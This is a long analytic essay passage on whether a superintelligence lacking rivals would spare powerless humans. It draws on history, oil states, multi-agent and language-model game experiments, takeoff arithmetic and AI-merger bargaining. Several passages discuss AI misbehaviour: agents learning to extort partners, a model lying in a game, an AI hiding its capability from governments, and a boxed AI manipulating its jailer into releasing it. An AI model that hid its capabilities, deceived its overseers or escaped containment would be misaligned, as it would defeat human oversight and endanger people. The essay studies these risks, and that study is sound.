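According to the Greek historian Thucydides, Athenian envoys told the small island of Melos in 416 BC that questions of justice arise only between parties with equal power to compel each other. The Melians refused to submit, so the Athenians besieged them, killed the men and enslaved the women and children. Eleven years earlier, the Athenians had voted to do much the same to the rebel city of Mytilene, but many of them regretted the cruelty of the decision and they reversed it the next day, though they still executed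 about a thousand of the rebels.

Shared ancestry doesn't reliably restrain conquerors either. In 1835 about 900 Māori with guns landed on the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand. The Moriori who lived there had the same Polynesian ancestors but had given up war many generations earlier. They met in council and decided to offer the Māori peace and a share of the islands' resources. The Māori killed about 300 Moriori and enslaved the rest.

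Conquest also produced some of the earliest campaigns on behalf of people who couldn't defend themselves. The Spanish priest Bartolomé de las Casas spent decades denouncing his countrymen's treatment of Native Americans, and in 1542 the king issued laws that banned enslaving them and stopped colonists from leaving their rights to native labour to their heirs. Although the king sympathized with the native people, he withdrew the ban on inheritance after colonists in Peru rebelled and threatened his rule.

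Slave owners needed the people they enslaved, but could overpower them and force them to work. In Mohseni's model of humans and AI, being needed gives the weaker party leverage only if it can withhold what it supplies. An AI that needed human labour might therefore still treat people badly if it could compel them to work.

Sympathy and pressure both helped end British slavery. Hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions and many refused to buy slave-grown sugar, although they had nothing to fear from enslaved people thousands of miles away. But in the winter of 1831–32 tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica rebelled, which convinced some politicians that slavery could not last. Parliament abolished it in most of the empire in 1833. It paid the owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's yearly spending, and paid the enslaved nothing. Most of those freed had to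 keep working for their former owners for several years as unpaid "apprentices".

### States that do not need their citizens

Governments usually depend on people to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers. A government that gets most of its money from oil can do without much of this. The political scientist Michael Ross and others have found that countries with a lot of oil tend to be less democratic, and argue that rulers who don't need taxes have less reason to give taxpayers a say.

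The pattern has important exceptions, such as Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil and remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no sign that oil and minerals generally made them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil industries from foreign companies and began to keep most of the profits. Oil probably does much more to help existing dictatorships survive than to destroy established democracies.

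Oil states can also treat their citizens generously. Several Gulf monarchies give them free health care and secure public jobs, though this may be a way of buying their loyalty. When uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending on things such as housing and wages. Migrant workers, who make up most of the population in some Gulf states, get far less than citizens do. They can't vote, and their employers can often have them sent home.

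*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI suddenly seizing power. Economies and governments have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually replaces people in these roles, a government could live on taxes from AI companies, much as some now live on oil revenue, and would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

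An oil-rich ruler still needs human soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, as many did in the revolutions of 1989. A ruler with AI police would not face that risk, so in this respect the danger would be greater than it is with oil. But people would start with courts, elections and considerable wealth, and Norway's experience suggests that institutions built while citizens had leverage can survive at least some loss of it.

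### Corruption as an evolved strategy

Human conduct may be a poor guide to what an AI would do with power. In *Why Does Power Corrupt?* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests that corruption by power is an evolved strategy. A young rebel sincerely believes he will rule better than the corrupt old chief, and his sincerity helps him win supporters. Once he has power, other inclinations take over and he starts using it to benefit himself and his family. He didn't plan this, but ancestors who changed this way left more descendants. There would be no reason for an AI without that evolutionary history to have such a mechanism.

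There are at least two other explanations of why powerful people behave badly. Glaucon's is that they always wanted to, and power merely made it safe. Another is that selfish people try harder to get power. The second explanation can't account for the results of experiments in which leaders were chosen at random, but it may explain much of political history.

Yudkowsky's explanation requires that our ancestors gained power often enough for selection to shape how they used it. Boehm's account of foragers who ridiculed, deserted or killed would-be rulers casts some doubt on this, since a person who became greedy once he had power would have been an obvious target. But the tendency to exploit power might be older than human equality, since dominant male chimpanzees also use their position to father more offspring. It might also have benefited people with only a little more influence than their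 neighbours, such as a successful hunter.

If Glaucon is right, the danger extends to any agent, including an AI, whose goals conflict with ours and whose good behaviour depends on punishment. If Yudkowsky is right, an AI might keep its earlier values after gaining power, where a human ruler would lose them, but this would be good news only if those values were good. Human kindness to the helpless might not carry over to an AI either. It probably owes much to parental care and empathy, which an AI might lack for the same reason that it lacked an instinct for corruption.

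### What people give up for the powerless

People care about some of those who can't resist or repay them, but they usually give up little to help. In 2024 the main donor governments spent about 0.33 per cent of their combined national income on foreign aid. California's hens got more space, which made eggs somewhat more expensive, but most of the voters who supported the change kept eating chicken. In Mohseni's formula, this looks like an α above zero but well below the level that would stop Ann from exploiting Bob when she had much to gain. Whether even a small α would lead a superintelligence to spare people depends on how much it would have to give up to do so.

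Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is a rare exception. After banning its own trade in 1807, Britain spent decades using its navy and diplomacy to stop other countries' slave ships, while its sugar colonies lost business to rivals that still imported slaves. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that the effort cost about 1.8 per cent of national income a year for sixty years, more than five times the share that donor governments gave in aid in 2024. About 5,000 British people died in it. Kaufmann and Pape don't think most of the country was willing to make such a sacrifice. They give much of the credit to a committed religious minority that held enough votes in Parliament for governments to need its support.

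## What artificial agents learn from playing against one another

We can't learn from human history what rivalry among equals does by itself, because people who grew up among rivals also had parents, customs and usually a religion. Researchers have more control over artificial agents. They can train agents as equals, then test whether one still acts fairly in a single anonymous game with a partner that cannot retaliate. If it does, something like the human mechanism may also work in machines.

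### How several agents learn at once

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and receives a number, called a reward, that reflects how well it did. It adjusts itself to make actions that earn higher rewards more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several of these programs, called agents, learn in the same game, each from its own reward. They have to adjust to one another, because an action that worked early in training may fail once the other agents have changed.

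Agents can easily learn to defect through this process. Suppose two new agents have the farmers' payoffs and each helps at random half the time. Helping earns an agent 1.5 on average and staying at home earns 3, so both learn to stay at home. After that, an agent that tries helping gets 0 instead of 1, so it soon stops. Retaliation could make helping the better choice, but only if one agent happens to discover it and the other learns to respond.

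Joel Leibo and colleagues studied social dilemmas in simple video games in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). In Gathering, two players collect apples and can temporarily knock each other out of the game. In Wolfpack, two wolves gain more by catching their prey together. Agents learned to hunt alone more easily than in a pack, so some failures to cooperate may come from a lack of skill. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) describes the main result as agents who learn independently ending up defecting even when cooperation would leave them better off. Later researchers added a dislike of unequal outcomes to the agents' rewards. Because they built in this concern for fairness, their experiments can't show whether rivalry would produce it.

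Partner choice helped agents cooperate without any such addition. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), by Nicolas Anastassacos and colleagues, agents that could choose their partners mostly cooperated after about 15,000 rounds of training. Agents with random partners quickly learned to defect and kept defecting. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020), Bowen Baker instead gave agents random stakes in each other's scores and left them unsure how large those stakes were. These agents learned to return favours.

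### Training language models on their own scores

Language models start with habits learned from human text, and these habits might protect them from this slide into defection. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, 2025) tested this by having models from several families play against copies of themselves, with each copy rewarded only for its own score. One game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with its name removed and its actions labelled A and B. In another, Trust-and-Split, two players divide coins that are worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other. They exchange messages about who values the coins more, then each proposes how many to take. Over many rounds, both do best if they tell the truth and let whoever values the coins more take them all.

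Every model family became greedy in every game. In Trust-and-Split, the models told each other the truth about their positions and then each tried to take all the coins. The players were identical and met repeatedly, so cooperation could have been stable in principle, but plain training on their own scores didn't produce it.

Ordinary chatbot training may have a milder effect of the same kind. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared seven families of small open models at three stages of training: after learning to predict text (the base model), after training on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds. In a public goods game, when contributing required the smallest sacrifice, the base models contributed 59.8 per cent of the time and the fully trained models 42.2 per cent. When it required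 the largest, the figures were 57.2 and 31.4 per cent.

The gap between base and fully trained models widened when they could see the last forty rounds instead of the last two. Averaged over six games, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in base models and about 11 points in fully trained ones. But the base models' higher cooperation may only reflect choices that were close to random. A model that chose at random would contribute half the time regardless of the payoffs, and the base models behaved much like this in the public goods game.

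Piche and colleagues then tried a training method called Advantage Alignment. The method strengthens actions that also benefit an agent's partner when the agent has recently done better than expected, and weakens them when the agent has done worse. Most agents trained this way learned something close to tit-for-tat: they cooperated, punished greedy partners and cooperated again when the partner did. Two of eight training runs still produced greedy agents.

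The ability to retaliate also affected how others treated these agents. A selfish agent learned to cooperate when it trained against the tit-for-tat agents. Another trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, and learned to exploit it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock in the rock-paper-scissors game that decided who valued the coins more.

The tit-for-tat agents were less fair to partners who never punished them. In a game of dividing items without messages, they earned 134 against 102.7 for a partner that always cooperated. In Trust-and-Split, they earned 44.9 against 37.1, although this gap is uncertain because results varied between training runs. They did cooperate with unconditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, but nobody had told them that these partners would never retaliate, so they may have cooperated to avoid punishment.

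### Cooperation through mutual extortion

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues found a way for selfish agents to learn to cooperate without a special reward (*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, 2026). The agents were small networks that had never read human text, so they could not have borrowed cooperation from people. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed programs with randomly chosen strategies. Each game was a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, and agents had to work out from the moves what kind of partner they faced.

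Agents in this mixed population learned to cooperate. To find out why, Weis and colleagues rebuilt the process in stages. An agent trained against the varied programs learned to recognize a partner's strategy during a game and respond with whatever earned it the most. They then froze this agent and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent could still adjust during a game but could no longer learn from one game to the next. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, steering it into cooperating while taking the larger share. When two extortionists trained against each other, each pushed the other into cooperating more.

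This is good evidence that comparable power can lead machines to cooperate, but it also suggests why that cooperation might not protect the weak. Two agents that could extort each other learned to cooperate, but an agent whose partner could not extort it back took advantage of that partner. Agents also ended up defecting against each other when Weis and colleagues told them at the start whom they were facing, or trained them only against another learning agent. Their cooperation depended on the conditions of play, and nothing about it suggests that they had come to value their partner's score.

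### Selection among language models

Competition can also change a population without changing any of its members, if successful agents spread and unsuccessful ones disappear. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of this kind. Six began with 24 agents, two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten classic strategies, such as Grim. After every phase, strategies with above-average scores gained copies.

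The payoffs were the same as the farmers', so Grim needs a δ of at least 0.5. The table shows how often the two newer language models cooperated as the chance of a match ending after each round increased. A higher chance of ending lowers the highest possible δ.

| Chance of ending after each round | Highest possible δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
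| 25% | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini almost stopped cooperating when the game was likely to end too soon for retaliation to matter. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating even though this no longer benefited it, and competition eliminated it by the third phase, while Gemini grew from two copies to 16. When the chance of the game ending was only 10 per cent, GPT-4o mini grew from two copies to three.

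These results come from one run per condition, with small models that newer ones have since replaced. The instructions also told the models to maximize their scores, so Gemini's defection may reflect obedience as much as selfishness. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) tested language models against 240 classic strategies and found that they tended to cooperate at first, retaliate when provoked, and forgive.

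Cultural selection can work on language models too, because one model can pass advice to the next. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play a donor game for ten generations. In each round, a donor chose how much to give, and the recipient received twice that amount. No pair met twice, but donors could see how recipients had recently treated others. The six richest agents survived each generation, and six new ones wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' advice.

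Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew more cooperative on average, while GPT-4o grew less so and Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little. But Claude's result depended on how much the first generation of agents gave. Cooperation developed in the three runs where they gave at least 50 per cent of their resources on average, but not in the two where they gave 44 and 47 per cent.

In another version, donors could also punish recipients by spending resources to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's. Gemini agents punished in 14.3 per cent of encounters and made their whole group poorer. Claude agents did so in only 0.06 per cent, and their groups grew richer than before. Recipients could not retaliate directly, because the same two agents never met again. But donors still had a reputation to protect, so giving could have been a way to earn gifts from others.

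### When one agent has more power

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) varied power directly. Four copies of a language model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each can take up to $30 a round, and whatever remains doubles, up to the original $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses. In one version, all four are equals. In others, one copy is a "boss" that sees what the rest have taken before choosing, or a "king" that can also take everything left. Some kings can lie to the others about the size of the pool.

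The table shows the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, for six of the eleven models. Each figure comes from five runs.

| Model | Four equals | One boss | One king | One king who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

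Many models that shared well as equals destroyed the pool when one copy had more power. When GPT-4o mini played the king, it took 96 per cent of what was left and the pool collapsed in the first round, so the king also lost eleven rounds of income. When Borah separately tested whether GPT-4o mini could choose a sustainable amount, it did so every time, so poor planning probably doesn't explain the collapse.

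GPT-4o and o3 better show what a more careful king might do. In example runs where the pool survived to the end, their kings took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last one. Under the game's payoff formula, a king who finds $60 left in the last round gets 20 points by taking it all and 15 by leaving it. Each of the other three loses 15 points if he takes it. These kings had an obvious selfish reason to hold back while the pool would grow again, and they held back much less once it wouldn't. Ann would behave this way towards Bob if she cared about him little or not at all.

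Borah's models had not trained as equals before they became kings, so the experiment can't show whether such training would have restrained them. The results also differ greatly between models. As king, Gemini 3.1 Flash, one of the other five, kept the pool from collapsing in every run and took on average only 15 per cent of what remained.

Other experiments vary how much agents gain or how well they play. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) gave two language models different stakes in the same game. When the difference was small, they still acted alike, and one passed up its most profitable immediate move. When the difference was large, each acted in its own interest. The change was sudden, whereas the Nash bargaining solution suggests that the terms of an agreement should shift gradually as power shifts.

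In *When Agents Lie* (2026), agents announced what they would do before acting. One Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 while the Claude agents averaged 2.62, apparently because Llama treated the others' announcements as promises. A Claude agent among GPT agents earned 2.00, and so did the GPT agents, but that was the payoff when every player acted selfishly. Being evenly matched therefore protected these agents from exploitation but did not make them cooperate.

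### Partners who cannot retaliate

Language models look generous in the dictator game. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2025) tested eight models on ten differently worded versions of the game. Most models usually split the money equally, which is more than people give away on average. When models departed from an equal split, they more often gave away the larger part, though a Qwen model was more selfish than the rest.

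This is weak evidence that the models care about the other player. They gained nothing by keeping imaginary money, and an equal split is the answer many readers would consider decent. Small changes in wording also had large effects. A Gemini model gave away much more when the instructions used "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin".

The models were also trained on text about these games and how people play them. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), reasoning models, like people, gave more in the dictator game after researchers induced sadness in them. Imitation of human behaviour explains this more easily than anything the models learned from rivals. Developers' choices matter too. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that 25 models played competitive games in similar ways but differed up to 48-fold in how much they cooperated, partly according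 to which company had made them.

Some evidence suggests that social training carries over to new situations. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), language models went through a series of lessons based mostly on games where defection was the stable outcome. They later earned over 27 per cent less than models that had not had the lessons, because they had learned to expect the worst of others.

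*Social Priors* (2026) comes closer to testing what an agent does without a history of punishment. It compared models trained to be prosocial or antisocial in a trust game, where a player sends money and the partner decides how much to return. When the models had no record of the partner's past behaviour, the prosocial ones sent more than the antisocial ones. After three exchanges in which the partner had exploited the sender, both kinds of model sent nothing. After ten, the prosocial models sent $4.30 on average, while the antisocial models sent almost nothing.

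It is unclear why a longer record of exploitation would restore some giving, and in a trust game it is the sender who depends on the partner to return anything. The prosocial models also expected strangers to return more, so they may have sent more out of optimism rather than kindness. Their training targeted a social attitude directly, so we can't infer from it what rivalry among equals would have taught them.

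### A test that would separate fairness from fear

None of these experiments trains agents among equals and then tests them in a single anonymous game with a partner who cannot retaliate. Existing methods could be combined to run such an experiment.

Researchers could divide identical copies of one agent into three groups. The first would train with partners of comparable power, using a method that reliably leads to cooperation, since training each agent on its own score often doesn't. The second would train with partners too weak to punish them, and the third would practise similar tasks alone. All three groups would need the same amount of training, and points would have to count towards each agent's reward, so that giving them away meant giving up something the agent had learned to seek.

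The researchers would then stop all learning and have each agent play a stranger once. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) uses a suitable dictator game, in which the agent starts with 100 points and its partner with none. The agent should know that the partner can't refuse, retaliate or tell anyone. An ultimatum game with the same points would show how much of the generosity depends on fear of refusal.

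Changing the price of generosity would also help to measure it. If giving up 1 point brings the partner *b* points, an agent that follows Mohseni's formula will give when

α ≥ 1 / (1 + *b*)

An agent that gives up 1 point so that its partner gains 9 needs to put a weight (α) of only 0.1 on its partner's points, but one that gives up 1 so that its partner gains 1 needs an α of 0.5. If the agents trained among equals gave up more points for each point their partner gained than the other groups did, rivalry would have taught them something that looked like concern for a partner.

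Giving to a powerless partner might still be only a learned shortcut. To check, researchers could remind the agents that the partner is powerless and give them more time to reason. An agent following a shortcut would probably then give less, while an agent that valued its partner's score would have no reason to change. A capable language model might also suspect a test and behave well for that reason, so the game would need to arise naturally within a longer task.

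The experiment should include both language models and small networks trained without human writing. If the small networks also gave to powerless strangers after training among equals, and gave less after the other kinds of training, they could not have copied this behavior from people. If only the language models gave, their fairness would more likely come from human text than from the games.

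## Whether a superintelligence would have rivals

Step 3 of the argument assumes that a superintelligence would have no rivals able to constrain it. Whether that is right depends largely on how fast AIs can improve themselves and on whether several powerful AIs would remain separate agents.

### How one AI could pull ahead

In the usual story, an AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself. The improved AI is better at research, so it improves itself again, and its lead over its rivals widens. Eventually it is more powerful than all of them combined, and it uses that power before they can catch up.

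Whether the lead widens depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose an AI takes over all the research on its own design and doubles its capability in 12 months. It now works twice as fast, but it has used up the easiest ideas, so the next doubling takes *c* times as much research. That doubling lasts

12 × *c* / 2 months

and each later one lasts *c*/2 times as long as the one before it. The table compares three values of *c*. In each case a rival follows the same path four months behind, which makes the leader 1.2 to 1.3 times as capable as the rival at the start.

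| *c* | First four doublings (months) | Time to complete nine doublings | Leader's capability relative to the rival's by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | 3.7 years | 6 times |
| 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 9 years | 1.26 times |
| 3 | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | 75 years | 1.01 times |

When *c* is 1.5, each doubling is harder than the last, but progress still accelerates because the AI's speed grows faster than the difficulty. The formula would give unlimited capability within four years, so a shortage of chips, energy or time for experiments would have to end the process. When *c* is 3, the leader slows down and the rival almost catches up.

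Millidge thinks runaway self-improvement is unlikely because it needs linear or better returns to intelligence, and most returns in the real world diminish. In this model, this condition means *c* is at most 2. He is right that there is such a threshold, but returns in other fields are weak evidence about which side of it AI research falls on. And a few years with *c* at or below 2 might be enough.

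Capability is also different from power. If power grew in proportion to capability, an AI six times as capable as each of ten rivals would still be weaker than all ten together. But a single invention, such as a way to disable every rival's computers, might matter more than this ratio. The leader would also have to act on its advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

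### What could hold a leader back

Plankton compete fiercely for sunlight in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced all the others. Millidge gives several reasons for this. An organism has limited energy, so it usually has to give up one strength to gain another. Each successful species also creates opportunities for others, such as those that eat it. And the more common a species becomes, the more other species gain by adapting to it. Millidge compares this effect, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection, to people banding together against someone who is taking over.

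Humans have outpaced evolution, though, because they can invent new weapons and tools within a lifetime, while other large animals need many generations to adapt to them. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that people and their livestock make up about 96 per cent of the total weight of mammals. A self-improving AI might outpace its rivals in the same way.

Human rivals can respond faster than animals because they can copy each other. Researchers change jobs and publish papers, companies train models on the output of better ones, and spies steal secrets. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union details of the American atomic bomb while he was working on it. Copying would be harder if the leading company stopped selling access to its best AI, and if that AI made the important discoveries itself, since unlike a human researcher it couldn't leave to join a competitor.

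Size also has disadvantages. Large organizations put much of their effort into getting their members to work towards the same ends, which is one reason no company has taken over the whole economy. But an AI made up of identical copies might avoid much of this work, because the copies could share what they learned and might all have the same goals.

Governments could also act against a leader. Seizing a data centre or cutting off its electricity is much easier than fighting an AI that has built its own power supply. But governments would have to notice the danger in time, and rival governments would have to trust one another not to take the lead. An AI that understood this would have good reason to hide how capable it was.

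### How close the race is now

The research organization Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests of AI systems into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models took the lead between then and June 2026, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

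These figures overstate how often the lead passes from one company to another, because they count changes between models, including models from the same company. When o1 took the lead, it replaced o1-mini, also from OpenAI, which had led for 96 days, so OpenAI was ahead continuously for more than six months. Epoch AI also counts any improvement as a change of leader, even if it falls within the margin of error. Still, the companies are close. In late May 2026, Epoch gave the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scores of about 159, 157, 156 and 155, and the uncertainty in each score was larger than the differences between them.

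Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give some idea of how fast capabilities spread. Between January and May 2026, the best of them were on average four months behind the best closed models. This counts an open model as having caught up once its score is too close to an earlier closed model's to tell them apart. If the open model had to score higher, the lag was six months. Epoch's earlier analysis, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

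The true gap is probably larger. Open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and companies don't always release their most capable models. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test that uses photographs of furniture assembly.

More recent comparisons also show open models close behind closed ones. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier in June 2026, but it scored 51 on an index where the best closed model scored 60. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that its successor, GLM 5.3, and another open model, Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success.

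This is good evidence that a company with the best model can't yet keep its competitors far behind, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if AIs took over the research. AI companies already use their own models to write code and help with experiments, so current models help somewhat in building the next ones. But the tasks people still do limit the overall speed. If AIs did 80 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go five times as fast. If AIs did 99 per cent, it would go a hundred times as fast.

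Most of the acceleration would therefore come near the end, when AIs took over the last few tasks. Companies may seem evenly matched while people limit the pace of research, but one could quickly pull ahead once it no longer needed people for research. A four-month lead is small if capability doubles once a year, but very large if it doubles every few weeks.

Test scores also don't measure power. A company with a slightly worse model than its competitor but three times as many chips could run more copies, and a government could take control of either company. To win outright, an AI would need to improve itself quickly and have a lead that others could neither copy nor stop. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely this combination is, but the present race gives some reason to expect that the first superintelligence would have rivals, at least for a while.

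### When many AIs are one agent

A singleton could also form out of many AIs without any of them winning a race. A company can run thousands of copies of one model, and whether they act as one agent depends on what they want. If every copy wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible, they have no reason to fight, because a paperclip made by any copy serves the goal they all share. If each copy wants a high reward for itself, they are rivals despite their identical design. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) makes the similar point that when superintelligences all want high reward, creating another one might do nothing for those that already exist.

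AIs with different goals could bind themselves to an agreement. Countries find it hard to prove that they will keep a treaty, but two AIs might jointly design a third, check that it would enforce their agreement, and give it control of their computers and weapons. If nobody could then overrule the third AI, it would be a singleton.

Millidge suggests that AIs might also merge and pursue a joint goal. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips has 99 per cent of the bargaining power, and it merges with one that wants staplers and has 1 per cent. The merged AI might maximize

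0.99 × value of the paperclips + 0.01 × value of the staplers

The smaller AI's goal gets a weight of about 1 per cent, but this may not bring it 1 per cent of the resources. If every tonne of metal adds the same value to either goal before weighting, the merged AI gains 99 times as much by making paperclips, so it makes no staplers. The smaller AI does better if extra resources matter less to each goal as it gets more of them. For example, if value grows with the logarithm of the resources, the best division is 99 to 1. When returns don't diminish like this, the smaller AI should bargain for a fixed share of the metal instead of a weight. The larger one has reason to agree if defeating its rival would waste more than 1 per cent of their combined resources.

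People would get a share in a merger only if they, or an AI representing them, had bargaining power. If ten equally powerful AIs merged and one of them faithfully represented people, human wishes would get about a tenth of the weight. People could also bargain for themselves while AIs still needed them to run factories and power stations. Even a small share might give people most of what they want, because human wishes are relatively easy to satisfy. Bostrom thinks we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred.

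But a bargain is worth little to people who can't tell whether the other side will keep it. Soares imagines an AI that builds parts of its mind so that only another superintelligence could understand them. Other superintelligences could see that it would keep its word to them, but it could still easily cheat people. AIs that could inspect one another might therefore reach agreements that leave people out.

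### Avoiding a fight

A more hopeful argument draws on nature, where agents with conflicting goals usually cooperate with, avoid or ignore one another. In Ethiopia, wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking their young, apparently because rodents are easier to hunt among the monkeys. People and jellyfish can hurt each other, but swimmers find it easier to move away than to wipe out the jellyfish. On this view, an AI's greater capability need not make it more dangerous, because it makes cooperating with others or avoiding them easier, as well as exterminating them.

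Some options may become easier much faster than others. An agent may give up almost nothing by attacking someone who can no longer strike back, while cooperating with them still means giving something up. A count of peaceful relationships in nature also doesn't show how bad the exceptions can be. People ignore most rainforest insects, but they kill vast numbers of them when they clear land for cattle. An AI that wanted land and energy could harm people in the same way without being hostile to them.

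Even agents of similar power sometimes fight when both would have done better to make a deal. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains that high intelligence doesn't rule this out, because the best choice for an agent that is uncertain can still turn out badly. Suppose an AI can demand 60 of the 100 units that it and a rival both want, or settle for 45. A weak rival would accept the larger demand, but a strong one would fight and leave the AI with only 20. If the AI sees a 70 per cent chance that its rival is weak, the larger demand is worth

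0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48

so it takes the risk, and three times in ten it ends up in a war that leaves it worse off than settling would have.

People count as agents of similar power only while AIs need them or have something to fear from them. AIs might protect people for their usefulness, as farmers protect bees because crops need pollinating, but only until someone invents a cheaper substitute. Or AIs might have no use for people, who would then be safe only until AIs wanted the resources they depend on.

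### Successors and distant colonies

Even a singleton could create its own rivals. To become more capable, it might have to build a successor, and like people building AI, it would then need to make sure that a more capable mind wants what its creator wants. If it couldn't do this, it would have reason to improve itself slowly or not at all. An AI that was merely ahead of its competitors would give them time to catch up if it were equally cautious.

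Distance would make it harder for a singleton to stay in control. A message travelling at the speed of light takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, and more than four years to reach the nearest other star. A mind that thought a million times as fast as a human could do nearly six years' worth of human thinking during even a three-minute delay. A colony around another star would have to make most decisions by itself, and its founder would learn of a rebellion only years after it began.

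But distant parts become rivals only if their goals diverge. Computers can check a copy of a goal against the original, so copying errors needn't build up. Colonies are more likely to diverge if they keep learning and come to interpret the same goal differently, or if each cares most about its own survival. A singleton could try to prevent this by sending out colonies that can't change their goals, though they might be less able to deal with surprises.

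### The cosmic host

Other civilizations might be the only equals a singleton from Earth would have. In a 2024 paper, Bostrom argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", an entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate the cosmos. It might consist of alien civilizations, superintelligences, gods, or beings running our world as a computer simulation. Bostrom thinks a host is likely because it could exist in many ways. For example, an infinite universe would almost certainly contain other advanced civilizations.

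Bostrom describes how the host could influence an AI on Earth even if the host is too far away ever to reach us. Suppose the AI cares about what happens in a distant region that the host controls. The host predicts how the AI will behave, and if it expects the AI to follow certain norms, it makes things in that region go more as the AI would like. An AI that works this out has a reason to follow the norms, even though the two never communicate.

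Bostrom concludes that we have reason to build a superintelligence that would be a "good cosmic citizen", meaning one that cooperates with others and respects the host's norms. The reason is partly prudence, but he thinks it may also be partly moral. For example, a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment on a train may have a duty to leave the window open if everyone else wants it open, even if he is strong enough to get his way. The host might also want us to build superintelligence, because a cooperative one could carry out the host's norms here far better than people can.

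Bostrom doesn't claim to know the host's norms. They might give every civilization one vote, or give powerful civilizations more. If the host exists, an AI that was unchallenged on Earth could be one of many comparable powers, with reasons to cooperate similar to those villagers have with their neighbours. This would help people only if the host cared about them, or if its norms protected the weak as well as its own members.

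*What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea rests on poorly supported assumptions about what superintelligences would want, whether aliens would be rational and expand, and whether such different minds would come to think alike. To adjust its behaviour to a host it has never observed, the AI would also have to work out what that host wants, and many possible hosts might want opposite things.

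### Soares on trade with an indifferent AI

Soares has argued against a related hope, that an AI with no concern for people would still leave them part of the universe because it was rational enough to trade with them. He considers agents that follow what he calls logical decision theory, which take into account that others may have predicted their choices and acted on the predictions. Two such agents can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, if each can tell what the other would do and cooperates only with a partner who would cooperate in return. But the same agent defects against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because nothing the agent does can change what the rock does.

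Soares thinks people would be in much the same position as the rock. Suppose a woman has locked up an AI that wants only paperclips, and it offers to give people half the universe if she releases it. She can't read its mind, so she guesses a 50 per cent chance that it will keep its promise. She lets it out because an expected quarter of the universe sounds better than nothing. But she would have made the same guess about a treacherous AI and released it too, so the AI gains nothing by being honest and loses half the universe. Honesty would benefit the AI only if she understood it well enough to tell whether it would keep its promise. Soares suspects that anyone who could do that could build a friendly AI instead. He also expects that a real superintelligence would simply manipulate her into releasing it.

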